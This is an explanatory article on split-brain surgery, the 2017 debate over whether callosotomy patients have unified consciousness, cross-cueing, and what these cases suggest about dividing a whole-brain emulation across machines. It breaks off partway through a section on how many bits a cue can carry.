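# Split Brains, Single Hemispheres and the Unity of Consciousness in Divided Brain Emulations

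## What are a divided brain and a divided emulation?

A split brain is a human brain in which surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the two cerebral hemispheres. They do this in people with severe epilepsy to make seizures less likely to spread from one hemisphere to the other. In some other patients, surgeons remove one hemisphere, or disconnect it and leave it in the skull. Doctors also anaesthetise one hemisphere for a few minutes before certain operations. Philosophers and neuroscientists have used these cases to ask how much brain tissue, and which connections, a conscious subject needs. A subject is whatever has the experiences, and they also ask whether a divided brain contains one subject or two.

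A brain emulation would raise the same puzzle. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation of a human brain would almost certainly run on many machines at once, and its operator could slow or cut the links between them, or delete half of the model to save memory. Would the result be one subject, two, or none? Nobody has emulated a human brain, so any answer is an inference from surgical patients and theories of consciousness.

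### The two hemispheres and what joins them

The cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, consists of a left and a right hemisphere, each with its own sheet of cortex. Most of their connections to the body cross over, so touch from the left hand arrives mainly in the right hemisphere, which also moves that hand. The left hemisphere serves the right hand in the same way. When a person looks at a fixed point, whatever lies to the left of it reaches the right hemisphere first, through both eyes, and whatever lies to the right reaches the left hemisphere first. Other senses divide less cleanly. Each ear sends signals to both hemispheres, and studies disagree about whether taste from each side of the tongue crosses. In most people, including nearly all right-handers, the left hemisphere controls speech, so information about what the left hand feels has to cross from the right hemisphere to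 the left before they can describe it aloud.

Most communication between the hemispheres crosses through the corpus callosum, and different kinds of information cross in different places. Fabri and Polonara (2023), in *Functional topography of the corpus callosum as revealed by fMRI*, reviewed the anatomy alongside about twenty-five years of their group's studies of patients and healthy volunteers. The front half carries fibres between the frontal areas that deal with planning and other higher functions. Behind it run the fibres for movement and touch, then those for hearing. The splenium, the rearmost part, carries fibres for vision and fibres from association areas (cortex that combines information from several senses) in the temporal and parietal lobes. Thick, fast fibres, 3 to 5 micrometres across, link the areas for movement, touch and hearing, and those at the back of the splenium link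 the visual areas. Fibres under 0.4 micrometres link the prefrontal and association areas. These have a longer conduction delay (the time a signal takes to travel along a fibre), so even healthy hemispheres exchange some information more slowly.

Published counts of the callosum's fibres run from 90 million to 800 million, and much of the spread comes from counting different things. Fabri and Polonara quote the widest range, 200 to 800 million, from a 1986 publication. In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) estimated about 260 million. They multiplied a density of 370,000 fibres per square millimetre, which earlier anatomists had measured under the microscope, by the callosum's average cross-section in MRI scans of 1,065 people, 689 square millimetres. A later microscope study, which they suspect slightly undercounted the fibres, found 283,000 per square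 millimetre, and that density would lower the total to about 195 million. Using another group's reconstruction of the fibres from scans of most of the same people, they got only 110 million.

Other anatomists have counted only myelinated fibres, which have an insulating sheath that speeds up the signal. Riise and Pakkenberg (2011), in *Stereological estimation of the total number of myelinated callosal fibers*, found an average of 138 million in ten Danish men aged 39 to 60. The same laboratory later found 90 million in twelve women with an average age of about 81, the healthy comparison group in Køster, Riise and Pakkenberg (2018), *The total number of myelinated nerve fibers is reduced in corpus callosum*. If roughly 70% of callosal fibres have myelin, as Fabri and Polonara report, the men's figure implies close to 200 million fibres in all. That is a reasonable number to use for a middle-aged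 adult, and no direct count comes near 800 million. The women's lower count is probably due more to age than to sex, since Rosen and Halgren found no significant sex difference among younger adults, but the samples are small.

Two hundred million fibres is a small number by the standards of the cortex. Rosen and Halgren estimate that the cortex has about 11.5 billion pyramidal cells, the neurons that send most long-range fibres. Even by their higher estimate of the number of crossing fibres, only about one pyramidal cell in forty-four has a fibre that crosses. They also estimate that the median number of fibres linking two cortical areas is about 6,200 within a hemisphere and about 1,300 between hemispheres.

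The anterior commissure, a small bundle below the front of the callosum, also connects the two hemispheres. *Redundancy circuits of the commissural pathways in human and rhesus macaque brains* (Ghulam‐Jelani, Barrios‐Martinez and colleagues, 2021) reports that it has about 3.5 million fibres. Using brain scans and the dissection of two human brains, the study traced its branches to the underside of the frontal lobes, the front of the temporal lobes with the amygdala (a structure important for emotion), and the visual cortex. Parts of the callosum reach the same regions by a different route and so provide a backup, though two of the three backup circuits take up a smaller share of the brain in humans than in macaques. The hippocampal commissure joins the memory structures of the two sides. Primates have much less of it than other mammals, and *Multimodal anatomy of the human forniceal commissure*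 describes even its existence in humans as elusive.

The two hemispheres share a brainstem, which regulates waking and sleep and passes signals between brain and body. Each hemisphere also connects with its own half of the thalamus, a paired relay station deep in the brain. Both hemispheres share one blood supply, so hormones and drugs in the blood normally reach both. None of this depends on the callosum. The halves of an emulation would share a brainstem and blood supply only if its builders modelled them and kept passing their values between the halves.

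### Four ways of dividing a brain

Surgeons and neurologists use four procedures that separate or silence a hemisphere. The table lists complete and partial callosotomy, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum.

| Procedure | What it cuts or silences | What it spares | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete callosotomy | The whole corpus callosum, usually with the hippocampal commissure beneath it | Both hemispheres, the brainstem and, in most operations, the anterior commissure | Permanent |
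| Partial callosotomy | One stretch of the callosum, most often the front | The remaining callosal fibres, often including the splenium | Permanent; surgeons sometimes cut the rest in a second operation |
| Hemispherectomy | One cerebral hemisphere, which surgeons remove | The other hemisphere, the brainstem, the cerebellum and usually the thalamus | Permanent |
| Hemispherotomy | The fibre routes between one hemisphere and the rest of the brain | The isolated hemisphere itself, alive in the skull with its blood supply, and everything that a hemispherectomy spares | Permanent |
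| Wada test | Activity in much of one hemisphere, through an injection of the sedative amobarbital into one carotid artery | Every fibre, the other hemisphere and usually the back of the injected hemisphere, which draws its blood from a different artery | Minutes |

Partial callosotomies vary widely. Of the 21 patients in Fabri and Polonara's studies, six had lost the whole callosum and thirteen had lost a front portion, from a third to four-fifths of it. One had lost the rear three-quarters and one a piece from the middle. Because of how the fibres are arranged, two patients with cuts of the same length can lose quite different kinds of communication between the hemispheres. The patients were between 15 and 46 years old at surgery. Epilepsy may already have changed how functions were distributed in their brains, which is one reason to be careful about applying the results to a healthy brain,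 or to an emulation copied from one.

### What counts as a brain emulation

The standard definition comes from a technical report by the philosophers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*. They separate emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does from the outside, and an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. In their formal version the brain has a state *x* that changes step by step,

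x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),

where *I* is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state *X* and its own update rule *F*, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, on top of that, *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that a real brain probably contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until the two systems drift apart. They therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

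Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopt the same distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if it were asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

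Sandberg and Bostrom's rule *f* relates one state to the next without specifying how many machines hold the state or how much physical time each step takes. On this definition, a model spread over a thousand computers and running at a tenth of normal speed can be just as good an emulation as one that runs in real time on a single chip. The definition does not settle whether it would also be just as much *one subject*.

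At the end of 2026, no human or animal brain has been copied in this sense. Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, reported in December 2025 that no validated working model existed for any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Leong (2026) reported in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that in September Google and the Janelia research campus released a wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Hobbyists soon used the map to play video games.

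These models are a long way from emulations. In the fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, only the wiring and the number of contacts between cells were measured. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the modellers gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these values cell by cell. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the September demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains were not conscious. A human emulation is likely a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

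### Three ways of dividing an emulation

**Split across machines.** A partition is a division of an emulation into parts that run on separate machines. Mammal emulations would normally be partitioned. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, while the largest single chips they considered hold 288 gigabytes. At the same memory per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or very roughly 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. They identify memory and the bandwidth between chips, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware limits at mammalian scale.

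Engineers would divide an emulation among machines in whatever way kept the traffic between them low, and the boundaries need not follow the midline of the brain. The surgical cases all involve separating the hemispheres or isolating one of them, so they offer little direct guidance about a boundary that runs through, say, the middle of the visual cortex.

**Slow links.** Here the parts still exchange messages, but the messages take too long. Engineers can make every machine wait until all messages for the current step have arrived. Simulated time (time inside the emulation) then passes more slowly relative to wall-clock time (time for the machines), but every simulated signal still arrives at the right simulated moment. Or they can let each machine keep running and apply late messages when they arrive, so a signal that should cross in a few hundredths of a simulated second may take a whole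 one. Only the second policy changes the computation. In the extreme case, a network partition, the parts cannot exchange messages at all for a period. If the partition followed the midline and the machines kept running, this would be the nearest thing to a callosotomy. It would cut off more than a callosotomy does, unless signals through the shared brainstem and the smaller commissures had another route across.

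**One hemisphere only.** An operator might run half of the model to save memory or money. Deleting the other half resembles a hemispherectomy. Leaving it running with no messages in or out resembles a hemispherotomy, and pausing it for a while is something like a Wada test. These comparisons are loose. Unlike drugged tissue, a paused program keeps its exact state. Many hemispherectomy patients are children whose remaining hemisphere has years to take over lost functions, while a sudden deletion would allow no time for this.

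Neuron counts are a poor guide to how much a deletion takes away. Most of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, so one hemisphere's cortex contains a little under a tenth of them. Its pyramidal cells, half of the cortex's 11.5 billion, account for about 7% of the brain's neurons, and its other cell types make up the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, so a model missing one hemisphere's cortex could just about pass. It would fail the stricter threshold in the web version of their work, the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025's *Research Report*, which requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

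### Three kinds of unity

Imagine a cook looking straight at a recipe on the wall. A pan starts to smoke at the left edge of her view just as the phone in her right hand buzzes. The sight of the smoke goes first to her right hemisphere and the buzz to her left, but the two belong together for her in at least three senses.

- *Phenomenal unity.* She has both experiences together, as parts of one overall experience. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025), there is something it is like for her to be in both states at once.
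- *Access unity.* The smoke and the buzz are both available to the same systems for report, reasoning and the control of action. She can think "the pan is burning, so I'll ring back later", which takes both pieces of information.
- *Behavioural unity.* She acts as one agent. Her left hand moves the pan while her right thumb rejects the call, and the hands do not get in each other's way.

An observer can check for behavioural unity by watching what a person does. Access unity takes a little more work to test, but it is testable because it is defined by what a person can do with information. An experimenter can ask the cook whether the smoke or the buzz came first, and she cannot reliably answer unless both are available in one place. She might have forgotten one of them or worked out the answer indirectly, but these are ordinary experimental problems that better experiments can reduce.

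Phenomenal unity is harder to test because it is defined by what her experience is like, not by what she says or does. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a zombie, an imaginary duplicate of a person that behaves identically but has no experiences. The notion of access unity still applies to a zombie, but a zombie has no phenomenal unity because it has no experiences to unify. Inferring phenomenal unity from behaviour therefore requires a further premise connecting the two. A common one is that phenomenal unity underlies and explains access unity, so that missing access unity is evidence of missing phenomenal unity. This premise is plausible, but some philosophers reject it, and much of the disagreement about split-brain patients comes from disagreement over it. With an emulation, engineers could probably trace which parts of the model had the information about the smoke at each simulated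 step. That would settle access unity in far more detail than any surgeon can, but it would not show whether there was one experience or two.

Counting subjects requires another premise. Some philosophers hold the Unity Thesis, that all the conscious states a subject has at one time are necessarily phenomenally unified. On this view, two simultaneous experiences that are not unified must belong to two subjects. If the thesis is false, a single subject could have a divided consciousness, so evidence of a division would not by itself show that there were two subjects.

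### The assumption behind any comparison

Lessons from brains apply to emulated subjects only if an emulation can be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulation detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, but defining the term does not show that one is possible. The 2007 workshop behind their report deliberately avoided theory of mind and personal identity, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave consciousness out. The case that an emulation can be conscious has to come from philosophy, chiefly from computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness whatever the hardware. If that view is false and nothing else about the machines makes them conscious, a divided emulation contains no subjects, however well it passes tests of access and behaviour.

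An emulation might also be conscious even though its builders left out something that the unity of consciousness depends on. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the importance of gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between neurons), glial cells and neuromodulators is still poorly understood. A model could omit one of these, reproduce the original's behaviour well enough to satisfy everybody, and still differ from the original in how its experiences are unified. Even a complete understanding of split-brain patients would then be an uncertain guide to what happens when a cable fails in an emulation.

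## What happens when the corpus callosum is cut completely?

For about twenty years, most researchers thought that cutting the corpus callosum had almost no effect. Surgeons in Rochester, New York, performed the first callosotomies in 1939. Victoria Rosen's *One Brain. Two Minds?* (2018) recounts that A. J. Akelaitis studied these patients extensively and found no significant change after the operation. Animal experiments gave the first sign that he had missed something. Roger Sperry, a biologist at Caltech, found that split-brain cats and monkeys also behaved more or less normally until he tested them under tightly controlled conditions. According to The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome*, he concluded in 1961 that each hemisphere perceived, learned and remembered independently. Sperry and his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga then began testing people.

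### Sending a picture to one hemisphere

Sperry and Gazzaniga needed a way to give information to one hemisphere at a time. Vision suits this well, because each half of the visual field goes first to the opposite hemisphere, but only while the eyes stay still. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, used a modern version of the method with a split-brain patient, DDC:

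1. The patient sits about 50 centimetres from a screen, rests his chin on a support and looks at a dot in the centre. The experimenter follows his gaze with an eye-tracker and starts the trial only when he is looking at the dot.
2. A shape appears to the left or right of the dot for 0.12 seconds. People need roughly 0.2 seconds to start moving their eyes towards something new, so the shape has gone before he can look at it. The researchers discard trials in which his eyes moved sideways by more than about 1.3 degrees.
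3. The patient replies. Depending on the experiment, he says what he saw, or he points or reaches with one hand.

Suppose the experimenter flashes a picture of a spoon to the left of the dot. The signals go to the patient's right hemisphere. In most people they would then cross the callosum to the left hemisphere, which controls speech, and the person would say "a spoon". After a complete callosotomy they can't cross that way, and the patient says he saw nothing or doesn't know. The experimenter then asks him to reach behind a screen with his left hand and feel several hidden objects. The right hemisphere has received the picture and also serves the left hand, so it can do the task alone, and the patient picks out the spoon. A psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning (2024) imagines him asking, when told he is right, "How could I possibly pick out the correct object" if he doesn't know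 what he saw.

If the spoon appears to the right of the dot, the classical account predicts that he will name it easily and find it with his right hand but not with his left.

The evidence for a split is an interaction between visual field and response type, meaning that the best way for a patient to reply depends on where the picture appeared. Any one of these failures alone has an ordinary explanation. A patient who can't name a picture on the left might see badly on that side, but then his left hand should fail too. The argument over split-brain patients since 2017 has largely been about whether the interaction exists.

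### What Sperry and Gazzaniga's patients could and couldn't do

The same textbook describes a 1967 experiment in which Gazzaniga flashed the word HEART with the dot between the E and the A, so that HE went to the right hemisphere and ART to the left. Patients said they had seen ART, but when he asked them to point with the left hand to what they had seen, they pointed to HE. A later patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but he did not know why he had drawn it.

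Patients also had trouble matching pictures across the midline. They could say whether two pictures were the same if both appeared on the same side of the dot, but most could only guess if one appeared on each side. This task is a particularly direct test of access unity.

The separation occasionally helped patients. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018), a letter that Gazzaniga co-wrote, describes two such experiments. In 1985, Holtzman and Gazzaniga showed people two different sequences of patterns, one in each visual field. Split-brain patients could remember both sequences, but people with intact brains couldn't. In 1994, Luck and colleagues asked people to search for a target in a cluttered display. The patients searched about twice as fast when the display was spread over both visual fields as when it was all in one, while healthy volunteers were no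 faster. The patients' two hemispheres seem to have searched in parallel.

Exceptions to the classical pattern appeared early, including in two Caltech theses. Johnson (1980) concluded that some patients could compare stimuli between the two visual fields. Myers (1984) found that patients could sometimes name or compare simple stimuli. They couldn't name more complex pictures in the left visual field, but they could say relevant things about them, such as what category the pictured thing belonged to or whether it was pleasant. One patient, L.B., produced some of the best evidence for transfer between the hemispheres, but other researchers warned that he wasn't very representative. A patient's handedness may also matter, since it affects how much language the right hemisphere has.

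Outside the laboratory, the patients seem ordinary. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, they see, hear, talk and move as before, their IQ doesn't change, and they don't notice any shrinkage of their visual field. A few struggled for a while with a left hand that seemed to act on its own. The patients seem normal partly because people constantly move their eyes and heads, so both hemispheres soon receive everything in view. But nobody has observed the patients' daily lives systematically and in detail, and most of this evidence comes from reports by the patients and people close to them.

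Split-brain patients' feeling of being one person is also hard to interpret. The neuropsychologist Edward de Haan has suggested that it might tell us little about how unified their experiences are. *Singularity and consciousness* (de Haan, 2021) proposes that perception, language and memory may run largely in parallel without being integrated, and that a sense of unity arises only when a person has to respond coherently to the environment.

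### The 2017 study of DDC and DDV

Most of the classical evidence was descriptive. Jarrett (2017) notes in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* that Sperry himself had hinted at exceptions, but that nobody seemed to have tested them systematically. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) set out to do so with two patients, DDC and DDV. Scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole callosum in both patients. They had the surgery as young adults, and the researchers tested them at least a decade later.

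The study had five experiments, with many trials in each condition, and the patients chose from a fixed set of answers. Dots, simple shapes, tilted rectangles and pictures of objects appeared on one side or both. The researchers varied whether the patients replied by speech, left hand or right hand, and used an eye-tracker to check that the patients were looking at the fixation dot when the stimulus appeared.

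In the first experiment, the patients had to report whether something had appeared and show where. They detected it almost perfectly, whichever side it was on and however they replied, and located it far better than chance. The results across all the tasks compare with the classical account as follows.

| Side of the flash | Reply | Classical prediction | 2017 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Speech | Fails | Well above chance |
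| Left | Right hand | Fails | Well above chance |
| Left | Left hand | Succeeds | Well above chance |
| Right | Speech | Succeeds | Well above chance |
| Right | Right hand | Succeeds | Well above chance |
| Right | Left hand | Fails | Well above chance |

In follow-up tests of one patient, the side on which a picture appeared still mattered a great deal. He was better at matching pictures to a sample when they appeared on the left, and to verbal labels when they appeared on the right. This fits the usual division of labour between the hemispheres, but the way he replied made no detectable difference. He matched pictures to a sample better on the left even when he answered aloud or with his right hand.

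Pinto's team then had him rate his confidence after each answer, to test whether he was conscious of what he was reporting or was guessing well without awareness. He was more confident when he was right, and the type of reply still made no difference on high-confidence trials.

DDC did show the classical failure to compare across the midline, and couldn't tell whether two stimuli on opposite sides were the same. But both patients said that they saw the whole visual field and controlled their whole body, and that their sense of unity hadn't changed since the operation, according to the paper's summary, quoted by Neuroskeptic in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*. The blog post advises treating these accounts with some skepticism.

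Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided visual perception without creating two conscious perceivers. In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), Pinto, de Haan and Victor Lamme developed this into a model of one conscious agent with split perception, much like a single viewer watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. If they are right, it's a problem for two leading theories of consciousness, global workspace theory and integrated information theory. *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017) explains that both theories imply that a brain stops producing a single agent once communication between its parts breaks down.

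The results support some kinds of unity better than others. They show that information about the presence and position of a flash reaches whatever controls speech and both hands, which is a form of access unity. The patients' failure to compare stimuli across the two visual fields shows that much of the detail stays in one hemisphere. The claim that response type makes no difference rests on a null result, and both patients were nearly perfect under every condition of the detection task, which left little room for a difference to appear.

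### Other explanations of the same results

Several researchers thought Pinto's team had ruled out too few alternative explanations, and the two sides debated this in letters to the journal *Brain*. Volz and Gazzaniga pointed out in a 2017 review that the eye-tracker had monitored the patients' gaze during the flash but not during the reply. A patient who glanced towards where the dot had been would have given the other hemisphere its position. This is a form of cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere informs the other through movement or sensation, and it was their main alternative explanation. Pinto and colleagues replied that such cues carry too little information, perhaps one bit, to explain success on the harder tasks.

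Signals may also have crossed through nerve fibres that the surgeons left in place. In a 2018 letter, Michael Corballis and three colleagues argued that both camps were paying too much attention to cross-cueing. They described a second visual pathway that runs from the superior colliculi, paired structures in the midbrain, through the thalamus to the parietal lobes. The two colliculi are connected to each other, so a rough signal about where something is could cross there. Trevarthen had proposed something similar in 1968, after work with split-brain monkeys. Pinto's team conceded that such a route was more likely than cross-cueing. DDC had also lost most of his anterior commissure, so signals are unlikely to have crossed there. The scans confirming that his callosum was completely cut matter because even a small remnant can apparently carry a lot of information.

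Another possibility is that the hemisphere that received the flash moved the "wrong" hand. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, especially the upper arm. Volz and colleagues use the case of patient J.W. to show how this can mislead researchers. When he saw the word "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if the two words had been combined in one mind. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. Presumably the two hemispheres had taken turns controlling the same hand.

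A hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side might explain why DDC and DDV could point with either hand, and why replies to a coloured circle were not significantly slower when the hand and the circle were on opposite sides. Pinto's team doubt this, because there's little evidence that a hemisphere can control fine pointing movements on its own side. It also can't explain how patients could describe things on their left out loud. Volz and colleagues wanted to see reaction times for these spoken replies, which Pinto's team hadn't reported. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard found that two patients could say which of two numbers had appeared on the left, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than for numbers on the right. A delay of that size would suggest that the information had taken an indirect route.

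The camps also disagree about what the 2017 study found. Volz and colleagues say that when the reply depended on the other hemisphere, the patient could report where a stimulus was but not what it was. According to the study's abstract, patients recognised identity well above chance "irrespective of response type". These statements are hard to reconcile, and Volz and colleagues accept in their letter that patients gave accurate spoken answers about the left visual field in several of the experiments. The finding about location is therefore much more reliable than the finding about identity.

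Finally, DDC and DDV had lived with divided hemispheres for at least ten years. They may have grown new connections, or learned to make better use of old ones. Jarrett similarly points out that the classical split could be real but temporary. If an operator cut the midline links in an emulated brain, it would have had no time to adapt, so patients tested soon after surgery would probably be a better guide than DDC to what happened next.

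### What both camps accept

In 2020 researchers from both sides published a joint review of the evidence. They agreed on more than their letters might suggest:

- Split-brain patients can report that something appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field. They can do this aloud or with either hand. It has held for every patient and every kind of stimulus tested so far.
- Many patients can't compare stimuli on opposite sides of the midline, though there are well-known exceptions.
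- Nearly all the patients tested can combine certain simple things across the midline. They can judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and they can see two dots that appear one after the other, one on each side, as a single moving dot.
- Perception is more divided than the control of responses.
- Fibres below the cortex, control of the arm on the same side, and cross-cueing could all contribute to the remaining unity, and none of them excludes the others.
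- The evidence so far isn't enough to say whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

Given the agreement about detection, patients in the classical reports who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they saw something but couldn't identify or name it.

The reviewers also proposed an experiment that doesn't depend on speech or hand movements. A patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something specific, such as an activity, while a scanner read each hemisphere's choice separately. If the two hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree on about a quarter of the trials. The reviewers think that uncorrelated choices would seriously challenge the idea of a unified mind. Consistent agreement would be weaker evidence for one mind, since two hemispheres with the same past might well have the same preferences.

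### Newer experiments, from 2023 to 2026

Pinto's group tested DDC again to work out why somebody with a unified mind couldn't compare two shapes. In the first of their two 2023 experiments, he saw two shapes at once, said aloud whether they were the same, and rated his confidence from 1 to 3. The shapes were on the same side in half of the 144 trials and on opposite sides in the other half. On same-side trials, he beat chance and was more accurate when he was more confident. On opposite-side trials, he did no better than chance. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21% of the same-side trials, and said the opposite-side trials were much easier.

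Pinto and colleagues think that the callosum normally joins the two halves of the visual field automatically and unconsciously, and that DDC had lost this process but still trusted it. They acknowledge that damage to his insight into his own abilities would also explain the result. I suspect the layout of the screen might too, because shapes on opposite sides were both close to the dot, and so easier to see, while in same-side trials one shape was far from it.

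In the second experiment, he had to deal with the shapes one at a time. A square or a circle appeared on one side. After he had looked back at the dot, a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the opposite one. He was supposed to name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark and answer "X" if he saw an X. He was right on 80.8% of trials when the two stimuli were on opposite sides and 74.2% when they were on the same side. In a control test with the same stimuli, he was still at chance when he had to compare them directly across the midline. The researchers concluded that deliberate, conscious integration survives the operation but automatic integration does not.

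That conclusion is too strong for these results. On the X trials, DDC could ignore the first shape. On the question-mark trials, he was 68.7% accurate across the midline and 58.7% accurate on the same side, with at most 48 trials of each kind. If he saw the question mark and guessed between a square and a circle, he would get about half right, or 24 out of 48. He got about 33 across the midline, a real but modest improvement on guessing, and about 28 on the same side, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. The paper gives p-values below 0.001 for both, which makes sense only if the researchers put chance at one in three because the response screen also offered an X. Choosing between a square and a circle also takes only one bit of information, the amount that Pinto's team accept a bodily cue might carry.

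The 2017 findings needed testing in other patients. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) reported that Pinto planned to do this while there were still patients to test. The most direct attempt so far has come from Michael Miller of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who is on the opposing side of the debate. He described it at a symposium in March 2026, summarised in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). The patients, in Bielefeld, Germany, had had surgery as adults within the last few years, and Bekir, Hopf and colleagues had already reported on this cohort in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025). Those with complete callosotomies showed the classical deficits on a wide range of bedside tests, including recognising objects by touch. Some of them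 also did a computerised version of the 2017 task while an eye-tracker monitored their gaze, and Miller found no sign of unified control across the hemispheres.

De Haan spoke at the same symposium and defended the 2017 interpretation in slightly weaker words. The 2017 abstract said that cutting the connections "does not create two independent conscious perceivers", while his symposium abstract says that it "does not necessarily create" two independent conscious agents.

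Miller's abstract gives no accuracy figures or patient numbers for the repeated task, so it can't overturn the 2017 study yet. The German patients also had surgery much more recently than DDC and DDV, and Miller's team may have tracked their gaze more thoroughly. Two tests could show whether either difference matters. If time since surgery matters, the German patients should answer more like DDC as the years pass. If eye movements matter, DDC should do worse when the researchers also discard every trial in which he moves his eyes before replying.

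## Can the body and the surroundings carry signals between the two halves?

A glance that reveals a dot's position is one form of cross-cueing. One hemisphere can also inform the other through a sound, a touch or an object in the surroundings. A patient can do this without meaning to, and perhaps without noticing.

The neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen saw the same tricks in patients who had rarely, if ever, met one another. Downey (2017), in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, quotes his account of a patient called R.M., whom he tested four months after surgery by putting everyday objects in his left hand and asking what they were. With an ashtray, it went like this:

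1. Touch from the left hand went to R.M.'s right hemisphere, which couldn't name the object aloud.
2. His left hand struck the table with the ashtray.
3. It made a distinctive sound, which reached both ears and so both hemispheres.
4. He immediately said what it was.

Most of R.M.'s other attempts failed. He held a watch to his left ear and still called it a pencil, and he called a pipe a pencil even with its stem between his teeth. But he named a pair of glasses correctly when he tried to put them on. Other patients pricked themselves with a pencil held in the left hand, and the left hemisphere then recognised the pencil. The left hemisphere can also cue the right by giving instructions aloud.

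Animals also cross-cue. In 1969 Gazzaniga studied split-brain monkeys that could do things their surgery should have made impossible. He suspected that they were tilting their heads to get information to both hemispheres, and when he restricted their head movements, their performance collapsed. He went on to claim that cross-cueing could explain every earlier report, in cats, monkeys and people, of a hemisphere guiding the hand on its own side. The head-restraint result was weak evidence for such a broad claim, and later work on patients such as J.W. suggests that each hemisphere does have some control of that hand.

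### A guessing game with one patient

In 1982 Donald and Valerie MacKay turned cross-cueing into an explicit game for J.W. They flashed a digit to his right hemisphere, and he guessed it aloud. He then pointed up with his left hand if the guess was too low or down if it was too high, and guessed again until he got it right. If the digit was 7, for example, he might guess "four", point up, guess "six", point up again, and say "seven".

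The MacKays tested Sperry's claim that a split-brain patient has "two free wills inside the same cranial vault". They distinguished pursuing a goal from supervising that pursuit by setting one's priorities and sometimes revising them. In their experiments J.W.'s hemispheres exchanged much information and many instructions, but the MacKays saw no sign of two supervisors. This is weak evidence for a single will, because a guessing game gives two hemispheres little to disagree about.

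The game is also weak evidence for two minds. Perhaps J.W. knew the digit all along but couldn't get the word out, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue, and the pointing helped him find it. Asking him to pick the digit from a printed row with his right hand would help separate these explanations. If his only trouble was saying the word, he should be able to pick out the digit at once.

### Does cross-cueing explain the 2017 results?

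Volz and Gazzaniga argued in 2017 that cross-cueing could explain unified control in split-brain patients. Pinto, Lamme and de Haan replied in *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017). The two groups disagreed partly about what the term meant. Pinto's team had described cross-cueing as "behavioural tricks", such as touching one hand with the other, which an experimenter would probably notice. Volz and colleagues meant movements of the eyes or facial muscles that patients had refined over many years and that might be too small for an observer to see. They accepted the complaint that nobody had formally defined the term.

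Pinto's team also argued from speed. DDC and DDV responded about as quickly with either hand, so a cue would have to work almost as fast as processing within one hemisphere. Volz and colleagues thought practice could explain this. People who walk or drive with divided hemispheres often have to react with the whole body to an obstacle that appears on one side, so they might become very good at passing on its location to the other hemisphere.

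This is possible, but results from older patients count against it. *The Emergence of the Capacity to Name Left Visual Field Stimuli* (Baynes, Wessinger and colleagues, 1995) describes tests of four people at least 12 years after surgery. Some of them could name letters or numbers flashed on the left, but they generally took 1.5 to 2 times as long as for the same items on the right. More than a decade of practice had not made naming equally fast. Location might be easier to signal, because it takes less information and people use it constantly. Still, each hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side better explains the equally fast pointing. Cross-cueing is a more plausible explanation for the patients' spoken answers.

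### How many bits can a cue carry?

In information theory, a choice among N equally likely answers carries log₂ N bits, so a choice between two carries 1 bit and a choice among eight carries 3. A cue that is sometimes wrong carries less, so a yes-or-no cue that is right nine times out of ten carries only about half a bit.

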